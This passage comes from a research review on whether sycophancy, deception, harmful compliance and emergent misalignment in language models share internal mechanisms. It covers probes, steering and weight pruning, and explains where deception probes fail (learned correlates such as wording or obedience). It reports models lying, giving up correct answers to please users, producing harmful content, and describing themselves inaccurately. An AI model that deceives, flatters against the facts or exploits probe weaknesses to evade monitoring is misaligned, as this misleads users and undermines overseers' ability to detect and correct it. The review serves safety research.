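If the early layers do not yet represent whether the answer is true, *t* is zero and the similarity is 1. The similarity drops to 0 when *t* becomes as strong as *a*. A single agreement component could thus produce the observed fall from 0.99 to 0.07, and the later realignment would follow if *t* became weaker than *a* again.

The steering results could have the same explanation. Adding *a* − *t* pushes the model towards agreement and towards falsehood. When the user is wrong, both effects push towards the user's answer. When the user is right, they push towards different answers and may cancel out, so true agreement hardly changes. Erasing *a* − *t* would also leave *a* + *t* intact when the components are equally strong, because the two directions are then at right angles.

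True agreement also had little room to rise, because before steering the models already agreed with every correct claim in the arithmetic and factual tests. They agreed with almost no incorrect claims, so a direction that strengthened all agreement would have increased only false agreement.

A harder set of questions, about common misconceptions, avoids part of this problem because Qwen3-30B accepted false claims in 49.8% of its unsteered replies. Subtracting the false-agreement direction lowered this rate by 4.5 points and true agreement by only 0.2 points. But true agreement made up just 6.2% of the unsteered replies. Relative to their starting rates, false agreement fell by about 9% and true agreement by about 3%, so the subtraction was much less selective than it appears from the point changes.

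The separation of praise from agreement is harder to explain away, since neither truth nor a lack of room accounts for it. The evidence still has gaps. The researchers inserted praise into the example replies, independently of whether the answer was right. To measure how often the model gave praise after steering, they had it complete a sentence that began "you are", and the more realistic benchmarks they used contained no praise to steer. The experiments show that flattery and agreement can occur separately in a model, but they don't show what makes an ordinary model start doing either.

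Separate mechanisms may also share an earlier cause. For example, a model might form one estimate of what the user hopes to hear and use it to control praise and agreement through different directions. Steering one direction would then change only one behaviour, making the two look independent, although changing the estimate would change both.

### Facts and opinions

Agreement might divide into further kinds. Baez and colleagues compared giving in to a user about a fact with giving in about an opinion, such as whether modern art is the greatest form of art. In each conversation, the user made a claim, the assistant disagreed, and the user objected with a stock phrase such as "No, that's not right." The model under test then wrote the next reply. For each model and subject type, the researchers collected 500 replies in which the model gave in and 500 in which it did not.

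They trained a probe to recognise sycophantic replies of one type, about facts or about opinions, and tested it on both. If the model represents the two similarly, a probe trained on facts should also work on opinions. The table gives the AUROC of each probe, including a combined probe trained on a mixture of the two.

| Model and test set | Trained on facts | Trained on opinions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
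| Gemma-3-12B, facts | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B, opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinions | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, the probes trained on one type performed almost as well on the other. In Llama, the probe trained on facts was only moderately better than chance on opinions. The steering directions for the two types were also similar in Gemma, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, but not in Llama, where it was −0.11.

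Steering gave matching results. In Gemma, the factual direction changed the rate of factual sycophancy by up to 68 percentage points, and the opinion direction changed it by up to 64. The rate of opinion sycophancy changed by up to 82 points with the factual direction and 80 with the opinion direction. In Llama, the opinion direction changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, but the factual direction changed it by only 19. Factual sycophancy in Llama was hard to steer with either direction, changing by just 22 points with the factual direction and 11 with the opinion direction. Some of the apparent separation in Llama may therefore reflect a poor estimate of the factual direction.

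Baez and colleagues also got lower rates of sycophancy in Llama by adjusting two directions separately than by adjusting one combined direction. The lowest rate was 7% instead of 14% for opinions, and 9% instead of 11% for facts. This result is useful for reducing sycophancy, but it is weaker as evidence of two mechanisms, because a search over two settings has more chances to find a good result than a search over one.

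Even in Gemma, where the two behaviours shared a direction, they were not equally common. Before the researchers balanced their data, Gemma gave in on 74.0% of factual claims and 25.9% of opinions, excluding unclear replies. The shared direction is evidence about what steering will do, but not about how often each behaviour occurs.

Gemma's wording may also explain part of its results. When it gave in, on both facts and opinions, it often told the user they were right to challenge it. A simple classifier using only the words of the replies detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.97 for facts and 0.91 for opinions, almost as well as the probes. The common direction could therefore partly represent a stock apology.

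Vennemeyer and colleagues found one pattern in several model families, while Baez and colleagues found different patterns in two. The results are compatible because the studies divide sycophancy differently. Vennemeyer and colleagues separate agreement from praise and consider only agreement about facts. Baez and colleagues ignore praise and divide agreement by subject. Agreement and praise could have separate mechanisms in every family, while agreement on different subjects shares a mechanism in one family but not in another.

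### Why separability is easy to find

A probe that separates two behaviours perfectly may not have found a meaningful difference between them. Each activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate any two groups, even if the examples were grouped at random. Researchers guard against this by testing the probe on examples it has not seen. If it still separates the groups, they differ in some consistent way, but the difference could be the topic, tone or length of the text.

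Baez and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish sycophantic replies about facts from sycophantic replies about opinions. It scored 1.00 in both models, including Gemma, where a single direction could steer both behaviours. Gemma represented the difference between a fact and an opinion, as one would expect of any competent language model, but it could still use the same mechanism for both kinds of sycophancy.

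A cosine similarity near zero is also easy to obtain. The similarity between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular. Noise in the estimates also pushes the similarity of related directions towards zero, so a similarity of 1 is too strict a standard for sameness. Vennemeyer and colleagues derived directions in the same way from arithmetic and from common factual claims in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the similarity between the arithmetic and factual directions was at most 0.68. Gemma's 0.84 for facts and opinions is above that figure and the smaller Llama's −0.11 is far below it, although comparing across models is only a rough guide.

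The prompts can also create separability. Jain and colleagues, who describe three modes of sycophancy, had Gemma-2-9B play a character in 948 situations. One character agreed with people to preserve warmth and harmony, another to win approval, and a third to avoid conflict, while a fourth was balanced and honest. In one situation, a respected doctor praises a patient who has unspoken worries about her treatment. All three sycophantic characters thanked the doctor and didn't mention the worries, while the honest one asked about them.

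The three characters' replies were hard to tell apart. From the text alone, and with a fifth, bluntly honest character added to the options, GPT-4o-mini identified the right character 57.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. It recognised the conflict-avoiding character in only 18.7% of cases. However, an algorithm without labels sorted the model's activations into the four characters with no errors.

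The researchers took those activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Since each character had its own written description, the algorithm may only have detected which description was in the prompt. A probe could probably distinguish a shy librarian from a shy accountant just as well, but that wouldn't show that there are two kinds of shyness.

Jain and colleagues tried to rule this out with 80 new situations that contained no character descriptions. A new probe distinguished the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But one group of situations involved a vulnerable person, another a chance to gain status and another a hostile opponent, so the probe could have detected hostility rather than any form of sycophancy.

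A better test is whether a probe trained on the characters also works on the new situations. Applied directly, the probe was right 35% of the time at layer 18, where guessing gives 33%. When the researchers rescaled each set of activations by its own average and spread, accuracy rose to 58% at that layer and reached 82% at layer 22, the best of the six layers they tried. The corresponding directions in the two sets had cosine similarities of only 0.08 to 0.12. Some of the difference between the modes seems to carry over, but much less than the perfect sorting implied.

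The same experiment also produced evidence for grouping the three modes together. All of them shifted the activations in a common direction, which accounted for about 40% of the variation from the honest character. They also relied largely on the same attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens. Of 96 heads, 26 mattered more for the warm character than for the other two, and none was specific to either of those. So the three modes are less like jadeite and nephrite than the clean separation suggests. But the common direction may also be a product of the prompts, because the researchers wrote all three characters to be willing to give way.

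An earlier paper, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025), proposed that sycophancy is a mixture of directions for personality traits. Its preliminary results in small Llama and Qwen models linked sycophancy most closely to extraversion. If sycophancy is such a mixture, its forms could share some directions and differ in others, and the question of whether they have one mechanism or several would have no simple answer.

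### Users, textbooks and other sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) suggest in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a model gives up correct answers because it relies too heavily on claims in its prompt, whoever makes them. If so, behaviour that looks like deference to users may have little to do with users. They use "in-context updating" to mean changing an answer in response to information in the conversation, which is usually a good thing, as when a model accepts a correction from a textbook.

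In one experiment, four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic received multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, along with a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. The models chose that wrong answer far more often when the sentence attributed it to a credible source, such as a professor or an encyclopedia, than when it was given as the user's own opinion. The more accurate a source was described as being in the prompt, the more often the models followed it. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

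If the models were seeking the user's approval, they should defer less when the user can't see the reply. The researchers told the models either that the user would read the answer or that only a private grader would, and checked that the models understood the difference. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This is good evidence that the deference isn't triggered by expecting the user to read the answer. It is weaker evidence about the origin of the behaviour, because training on human approval could have created a habit of deferring that persists when the user won't see the answer.

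Claude Opus 5 scores much lower on sycophancy than Claude Sonnet 5, but the difference seems to come mostly from how readily they change any answer, not from Opus 5 being better at telling strong evidence from weak. On half of the questions in this test, the model had first answered wrongly and the added claim gave the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 also followed credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Both models therefore followed the user about four-fifths as often as they followed credible sources.

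Six models are too few to establish a general correlation, and a model that is more confident in its answers will resist every source. To hold the model fixed, Shapira and colleagues added instructions against sycophancy to each of the six and steered two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Interventions that reduced deference to users more also tended to reduce acceptance of credible sources more. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones.

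They then looked for a shared mechanism in the weights of the two open models:

1. They collected 512 examples in which the model gave in to an unsupported opinion or doubt from the user.
2. For each weight *w*, they calculated −*w* ∂ℓ/∂*w*, where ℓ is low when the model finds a reply probable. This estimates how much less probable the sycophantic replies would become if the weight were zero.
3. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions.
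4. They set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the rest to zero, out of several billion.

On new questions, the share of answers that Llama changed under pressure from the user fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Zeroing the chosen weights left the models about as good as before on most tests of general ability, but it also made them less responsive to reliable sources, although the researchers had used no examples of such sources to choose the weights. When a reliable source gave Llama the right answer to a question it had got wrong, Llama's log-odds shifted towards that answer by 2.86, down from 6.14 before the zeroing. When a user gave the same answer, the shift fell from 5.91 to 2.95.

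The researchers also chose a second set of 1,000 weights using only examples with reliable sources. In Llama, 38.8% of these weights were also in the sycophancy set, as were 30.2% in Qwen. By comparison, two sets chosen for sycophancy from different examples overlapped by 84.7% in Llama and 69.9% in Qwen, while sets chosen for recalling facts overlapped with the sycophancy set by 1% or less. The two behaviours share some weights, but fewer than half as many as they would if they were the same behaviour.

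The pruning results also hint that factual sycophancy in Llama involves partly different weights for adopting a suggestion and for losing confidence in the model's own answer. Removing the weights reduced the effect of an asserted answer by 35% to 53%, depending on the source and whether the answer was right. It reduced the effect of a doubt expressed without an alternative answer by only 11% to 17%. In Qwen, the two reductions were similar.

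Other evidence suggests that users still have some special influence. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models of about seven billion parameters, each from a different family. A user's wrong opinion led the models to choose the wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. The models agreed more often with claims that began with "I believe" than with "They believe", which suggests that the content of the claim was not all that mattered. Shapira and colleagues found that an unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

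Wang and colleagues also found that it made almost no difference whether users described themselves as beginners or experts, although a careful reasoner would give more weight to an expert. The newer models that Shapira and colleagues tested did respond to the credibility of outside sources. This contrast may reflect the models' age and size, or the difference between citing an expert and claiming to be one.

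### What to split and what to absorb

Evidence supports two of the four possible verdicts on a category, splitting and absorbing, for different parts of sycophancy. The best evidence comes from interventions that change one behaviour and leave another alone. Probes are weaker evidence because they can succeed by detecting any consistent difference between examples.

Two kinds of intervention support treating praise and agreement as separate behaviours. In three models, steering either one had little effect on the other. Pruning the weights behind factual deference also didn't consistently reduce other forms of sycophancy. Llama's rate of overly positive feedback on users' work went from 49.4% to 49.9%, and Qwen's rose from 42.2% to 47.9%. Their scores for social sycophancy in open-ended conversations, such as validating users and accepting their view of a situation, fell by less than two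 points from starting levels above 90%.

An engineer could reasonably treat agreement about facts and agreement about opinions as one steering target in Gemma-3-12B, but should expect to need two in Llama-3.1-8B. The evidence for splitting agreement into the warm, approval-seeking and conflict-avoiding modes is much weaker, because it comes from one model and may depend on how the researchers wrote the prompts.

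Of the behaviors called sycophancy, factual deference has the strongest case for belonging to a wider category. Removing the same 1,000 weights from Llama halved its response to a correct answer from a reliable source but left its feedback as positive as before. In that respect, giving in to a user about a fact is more like believing a textbook than praising a bad poem, although most researchers would call giving in and praising the poem sycophancy, but not believing the textbook. The wider category also leads to a useful prediction, that training a model to resist users may make it ignore good corrections.

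Sycophancy should not be completely absorbed into a broader category, because most of the important weights were not shared and models treat a claim from the user differently from the same claim from a stranger. A developer who wants to know how often a model will accept users' mistakes still has to test it with users.

All of these conclusions concern mechanisms inside trained models. They leave open whether a shared cause in training makes sycophancy a single kind, which Boyd's account would allow.

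## The same test on deception, harmful compliance and emergent misalignment

Researchers have also looked for shared mechanisms behind other labels. Probes for deception often fail on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, but harmful answers on very different subjects seem to depend on many of the same weights.

### How far deception probes transfer

In this research, a model lies if it asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is whatever it says consistently when it has no reason to lie. Deception also includes misleading someone by leaving things out.

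To train a deception probe, researchers often tell a model to pretend to be an honest person in one case and a deceptive person in the other, then supply the same opening words of a reply, such as "The blue whale is the". Because the words are identical, the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the model's activations.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested such probes on ten collections of replies from Gemma-2-9B. A probe with standard instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689, with scores ranging from 0.374 to 0.984. It did best on a game in which the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, and worst where pressure led the model to contradict facts it had learned. Probes trained on part of a collection and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations did contain the information needed to classify the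 replies.

The researchers also wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and trained a probe on each. The best all-purpose probe they found averaged 0.721, compared with 0.797 when they chose the best type-specific probe for each collection. They conclude that deception is heterogeneous and that developers should match probes to the type of deception that concerns them most.

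The 0.797 is partly a result of choosing the best probes after seeing their scores. The probe that scored best on half of a collection also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, so the differences are not all luck. When the researchers generated new examples of each type of deception, the matching probe was among the best three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about three by chance. But the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. Natarajan and colleagues accept that their probes partly detect a shared intent to deceive.

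*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared deception that a prompt asks for with deception that Llama-3.1-70B produced without being asked when a scenario gave it an incentive. The table shows the AUROC of the best probes for each combination.

| Trained on | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 1.000 | 0.918 |
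| Spontaneous deception | 0.999 | 0.981 |

Both probes transferred well, but the one trained on spontaneous deception transferred better. A probe trained on instructed deception may partly detect the instruction, which is absent from the spontaneous cases. A probe trained to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty in instructed replies transferred badly to spontaneous ones, recognising only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions.

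Steering gives better evidence of a common mechanism. Another language model rated how far each reply misled by omission, on a scale from 0 to 100. Luikham lowered the average rating in the spontaneous scenarios from 49.7 to 17.4 by subtracting the direction derived from instructed omissions, and to 14.0 by subtracting the one derived from spontaneous omissions. For fabrication, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of a small set of fabricated replies honest, compared with 35% for random directions. In this one model, a direction derived from instructed deception therefore also reduces spontaneous deception. In the sycophancy experiments, by contrast, steering praise had little effect on agreement.

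### Two readings of a failed transfer

If a probe detects one kind of lie but misses another, deception may be several different things. Or the probe may have learned a feature that merely correlated with lying in its training data, such as negation or writing style.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained probes on direct lies and tested them on cases in which Mistral-Small-3.1-24B falsely denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. All five types of probe failed badly, scoring between 0.12 and 0.19. A probe trained on some of the denials, using the model's activations at a follow-up question, scored about 0.95 on the rest.

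If the two sorts of lie were unrelated, the first five probes should have scored about 0.5. A score of 0.13 means that a probe ranks an honest reply above a lie 87% of the time. This could happen if a probe's output is the sum of a part that tracks deception and a part that tracks some correlate. Suppose lies exceed honest replies by an average of *D* on the first part and *C* on the second. Both differences are positive in the training data, so the probe works. If lies have less of the correlate than honest replies in the new data, *C* is negative and the difference in total output is *D* − |*C*|. The probe then ranks most replies the wrong way round when |*C*| is much larger than *D*.

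Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents direct lies and false denials in opposite ways. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, give reason to suspect that the wording of the replies explains the result instead. In the Llama version of the same benchmark, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing an answer, while most honest replies do not. Checking only for such denials, without using activations, would separate lies from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.916.

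Random directions also produce extreme scores on this data. At Llama's middle layer, the top 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.926. Reversing a direction turns a score of 0.926 into 0.074, so about as many must score below 0.074. If Mistral is similar, a score of 0.13 may show only which kind of wording the probe happened to score higher.

Obedience also correlates with honesty, and the probes tested in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had mostly learned to treat disobedient answers as dishonest. In one test, a user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is right but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On Llama-3.3-70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on this test, and the exception tended to rate honest answers as more dishonest than lies on several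 other tests.

The researchers also had models play characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many earlier probes did well when true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from the character, because the prompt alone distinguished them. When both kinds of answer were placed under the same character's prompt, the score of a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The score of another probe, which used the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

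Changing the training data fixed most of this. The researchers trained a new probe on simple facts, including cases in which the prompt ordered the model to answer wrongly, which separated truthfulness from obedience. The new probe scored 0.976 on the same character test. We should expect this if the earlier probes had learned a correlate. But the new probe detects statements that contradict what the ordinary assistant would say, and an actor playing a flat-earther contradicts the facts without deceiving anyone. The probe's success is therefore better evidence for a general signal of falsehood than for deception as a natural kind.

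Other probes raise false alarms for similar reasons. The position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* reports that, in stress tests, existing deception probes often flagged replies that weren't meant to mislead anyone. These included sarcasm, answers in a game where every answer had to be wrong, and recitations or translations of someone else's deceptive line.

Successful transfer can be just as misleading. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, scored a perfect 1.000 on lies about others. But all the lies followed the same template, which the probes may have learned to recognise. In a control in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the replies stated no value that could be true or false, yet probes could still identify which instruction the model had received.

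### A result that would separate the readings

One proposed solution is to train probes on many types of lie at once. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for five types of true and false statements, including definitions, facts about fiction and ethical judgements. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the types together worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction for truth exists, and that training on a single type can miss it.

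This refutes the inference from failed transfer to the absence of anything general. It is weaker evidence that the different lies have something in common. Suppose one sort of lie shifts the activations along a direction *u* and another shifts them along an unrelated direction *v*. The combined direction *u* + *v* detects both, because

*u* · (*u* + *v*) = |*u*|² and *v* · (*u* + *v*) = |*v*|²

when *u* and *v* are perpendicular. A probe trained on both could therefore succeed even if they shared nothing. Ying and colleagues also found that steering along the general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along directions for particular sorts increased it. The model may therefore not use the general direction to decide what to say.

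A better test leaves one sort of lie out of the training data. Al Zami and colleagues did this with six collections for Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on a single collection averaged 0.732 on the others. Probes trained on five averaged 0.850 on the sixth, or 0.915 without the denials of hazardous knowledge. Variety in the training data therefore helps even with unfamiliar lies, which we would not expect from the example of *u* and *v*. The collections might still share correlates, such as prompts that put pressure on the model.

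To separate the two readings, researchers would need to combine this test with control of the wording:

1. Collect several sorts of lie, and match the lies and honest replies for wording, style and obedience.
2. Train a probe on all but one sort.
3. Without retraining the probe, test it on the sort left out.
4. Train a second probe on that sort, to check that the activations contain a signal at all.

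If the first probe succeeds, earlier probes probably failed because they tracked correlates of lying. If only the second succeeds, the model represents the two types of lie differently. The third step matters because a retrained probe can succeed by finding a new signal. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends scoring one frozen direction across conditions for this reason.

Al Zami and colleagues come close to such a test by comparing lies and honest denials with identical wording, "I do not know the answer." The reply is a lie only when the model has the answer. They tried directions derived from role-play, such as the difference between deceptive and honest characters. On Llama, the three main directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721, no better than the best random directions, whose upper limit was 0.733.

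They also built a direction for knowledge by placing the same denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could. On the identical replies, this direction scored 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, both above the limit for random directions. It passed narrowly in Qwen and failed in Gemma, where the researchers had only 34 lies. So in some models, a false denial of knowledge seems to leave a trace that a general direction for deceptive characters largely misses. This is some evidence for splitting deception into more than one category, though the lies and honest denials answered different questions.

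Two behaviours can also share parts of the network even if a probe for one fails on the other. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) ranked the attention heads in twelve open models by how strongly they responded to a user's mistaken opinion, and again by how strongly they responded to false statements that no user had endorsed. The two rankings shared 40% to 87% of their top heads. In seven models, 25% to 74% of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads when the prompt told the model to lie. When models agreed or disagreed with opinions on questions that had no factual answer, they used many of the same heads, but these heads wrote to the activations in a direction almost perpendicular to the one for factual claims.

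Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with false claims from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy in judging facts. Pandey concludes that these heads carry a signal that a statement is wrong. An honest model needs the same signal to correct a user, so the shared heads are poor evidence that deception is a distinct kind. They fit better with a wider category of responses to errors, which would include giving in to them, lying about them and correcting them.

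### Harmful compliance

A model shows harmful compliance when it gives a harmful answer to a request it should have refused. The label covers malware, hate speech, instructions for physical harm and privacy violations, which have little in common as text. It might easily have been a gerrymandered category, like the category of outputs that would embarrass the developer.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found evidence in Llama and Qwen models that different types of harmful output share a mechanism. When they removed a very small set of weights, as in the pruning experiments on sycophancy, the models produced far less harmful content but kept most of their general abilities. Weights chosen for one type of harm also mattered for other types, even though the researchers had excluded requests that fit both. The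 sets for two types of harm overlapped substantially, but a set for harm shared almost no weights with a set for answering trivia questions.

The method doesn't always find a separate mechanism. When researchers tried it on factual knowledge, they could not remove that ability without damaging others. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers, so the targeted weights did not contain everything the models knew about harm. The researchers could also impair either refusal or the production of harmful content while leaving the other intact, which is a double dissociation.

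Much of the harmful output requires these weights, but it also depends on general language ability. The category's boundary isn't perfectly sharp either, since the altered models followed instructions somewhat less well and refused more harmless questions about finance. Even so, an engineer who reduces one type of harmful answer this way has good reason to expect fewer of the others, while there is no similarly good reason to expect praise and factual deference to fall together.

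Developers may have helped create this kind. The weights are easiest to separate in models that have had alignment training, and developers list malware and hate speech among the things models should refuse. If so, Hacking's point about psychiatric categories would apply in a new way, because a list that people drew up would have changed the models so that the items on it shared a mechanism.

### Emergent misalignment

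Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow area makes the model behave badly in unrelated areas. For instance, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may give harmful answers to questions that aren't about programming.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless recommendations about extreme sports. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the original model's activations towards a direction for misaligned replies. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three versions. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001.

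They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The table shows the percentage of replies that another language model judged misaligned but coherent.

| Fine-tuned on | Before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
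| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The heads clearly contribute to misalignment in the financial and sports versions. The medical result is weaker: the 95% interval for the difference from random heads is 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points. Each figure in the first two columns comes from 144 replies to only nine prompts.

Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one version to another. This restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the receiving version's own heads had on its preference for a fixed harmful reply over a harmless one. By this measure, the heads seem to function similarly in all three versions.

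All three versions started with the same weights and went through almost the same training procedure. Fine-tuning adjusted existing heads, so it is not very surprising that the same ones changed. In Griffiths's terms, the resemblance is a homology, and it supports predictions about other descendants of the same model. But a particular head in Qwen2.5-3B does not necessarily have a counterpart in a Llama model, let alone in a network without attention. For a question about architectures, fine-tunes of one base model count as a single case, however many there are.

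Orgad and colleagues found a similar pattern in model weights. Removing a small set of weights before fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment, and removing weights identified with one subject usually reduced it for another. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the training examples. Removing the weights behind harmful compliance did not reduce emergent misalignment, so the two categories appear to depend on different weights, although both concern harmful output.

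### When conduct and self-description differ

If emergent misalignment gives a model a consistently malicious character, a model that behaves badly should also describe itself as bad. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on six subjects. They showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

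The versions trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, security and legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet when the researchers took the worst of ten replies to each question, the latter three gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions.

The versions differed in the same way when they had to pick out their own replies. When each was shown one of its harmful replies and a harmless alternative, the financial version picked its own 99% of the time and the insecure-code version only 14%. Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar but smaller split. In a preliminary analysis of activations, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in every version.

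Emergent misalignment may therefore be a reasonable category for predicting harmful conduct but not what a model says about itself. Haseeb and Tahir used the same three training subjects whose models described themselves as misaligned. Heads shared across models trained on those subjects are weak evidence about a model trained on insecure code, even one that starts from the same weights.

Someone who sorted these behaviours by reading transcripts would get much of the sorting wrong. Generating malware and generating hate speech look unrelated but depend partly on the same weights. The same sentence can also be a lie in one case and an honest admission of ignorance in another. Each label needs its own test, because a shared mechanism behind harmful compliance doesn't guarantee that there is one behind deception.

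## Testing whether findings carry over to other model families

Suppose a researcher has tested models from several developers and found that those that flatter users also tend to abandon correct answers. To get some idea of whether the same would hold for a developer whose models she has never tested, she can set aside one developer's results, work out the pattern from the others, and check how well it predicts the results she set aside. She then repeats this for every developer.

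### Leaving out a whole family

Let *y<sub>m</sub>* be the rate at which model *m* gives up correct answers, and *ŷ<sub>m</sub>* the rate she predicts from its flattery score, using only models from other families. Her average error over *n* models is

*E* = (1/*n*) Σ |*y<sub>m</sub>* − *ŷ<sub>m</sub>*|

She also needs *E*<sub>0</sub>, the error from a method that ignores flattery, such as predicting the average rate in the other families. Knowing about flattery improved her prediction only if *E* is smaller than *E*<sub>0</sub>.

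Besides the average, she should compare her prediction from flattery with one from capability alone. More capable models tend to behave better in general, so capability might predict just as well. *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (2026), which predicts how models will respond to further training, uses both comparisons. Its program learns from two families and predicts the results for the third. It stores the predictions with a digital fingerprint before it opens the third family's results, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

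An invented example shows why she has to leave out the whole family. Four developers, A to D, have two models each:

| Family | Flattery scores | Correct answers given up (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 24 | 30, 34 |
| B | 40, 44 | 70, 66 |
| C | 60, 64 | 20, 24 |
| D | 80, 84 | 60, 64 |

The researcher predicts that a new model will give in as often as the tested model with the closest flattery score. If she tests this rule by setting aside one model at a time, without regard to family, her predictions are off by only 4 percentage points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average of the remaining seven models. Flattery looks like an excellent predictor in this test, but the closest score always belongs to the other model from the same developer.

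The rule fails if she sets aside both of a developer's models. For the model in family B with a flattery score of 40, the closest remaining score is 24, in family A, so the rule predicts that the model will give in 34% of the time. It actually gives in 70% of the time. Over all eight models, the average error is 39.5 points, compared with 25.3 for guessing the average of the other families. In the one-at-a-time test, the flattery score only served to identify a model's family, and her data already included the other model from that family.

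Real model families share weaknesses in much the same way. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that includes tests of grammar, uses items that fooled a panel of models from five families. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores of Meta's models rose by 0.12 when the benchmark was limited to items chosen without Meta's panel model. DeepSeek's and xAI's models gained 0.07 when their own panel models were left out in the same way. The effect persisted when the panel models' own scores were excluded, so an item that fools one model is more likely to fool others in its family.

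Some predictions hold up under the stricter test of leaving out a whole model family. *PhyloLM* (2024) uses how similarly models continue short pieces of text to predict their benchmark scores. When it left out each family in turn, the correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.68. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), the best method predicted full benchmark scores from a tenth of the questions. For left-out families, its predicted ranking of models had a Kendall correlation of 0.80 with the true one, where 1 means the same order. But that method used the new models' answers to some of the same questions. This is like predicting the result of a long pushback test from a short one, which is easier than predicting it from a flattery test.

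The number of families limits how much such a test can establish. If flattery were a useless category with an even chance of beating the average in each left-out family, it would still succeed in all four of four families about one time in 16. With five families, it would succeed in all of them about one time in 32. Adding more models from the same developers would not change this. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) point out in *Counting (on) large language models* that much of the literature has no framework for counting models. Researchers must decide, for instance, whether a base model and its chat version are two cases or one.

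### What might carry over

A finding about several behaviours can carry over to a new model family in different ways. For example, the behaviours may be correlated there too, which researchers can check without looking inside the models.

The angles between directions within a model may also carry over to other families. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for praise and agreement were far apart in Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models. Baez and colleagues, however, found that the similarity between giving in on facts and giving in on opinions was high in Gemma but slightly negative in Llama.

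A direction itself may also work in another model, once researchers have mapped one model's activations onto the other's. An engineer could then use a lie detector built for Llama on Qwen without collecting a new set of lies.

None of these guarantees the others. For example, flattery and false agreement could be correlated across families because careful developers train against both, even if their directions are perpendicular in every model.

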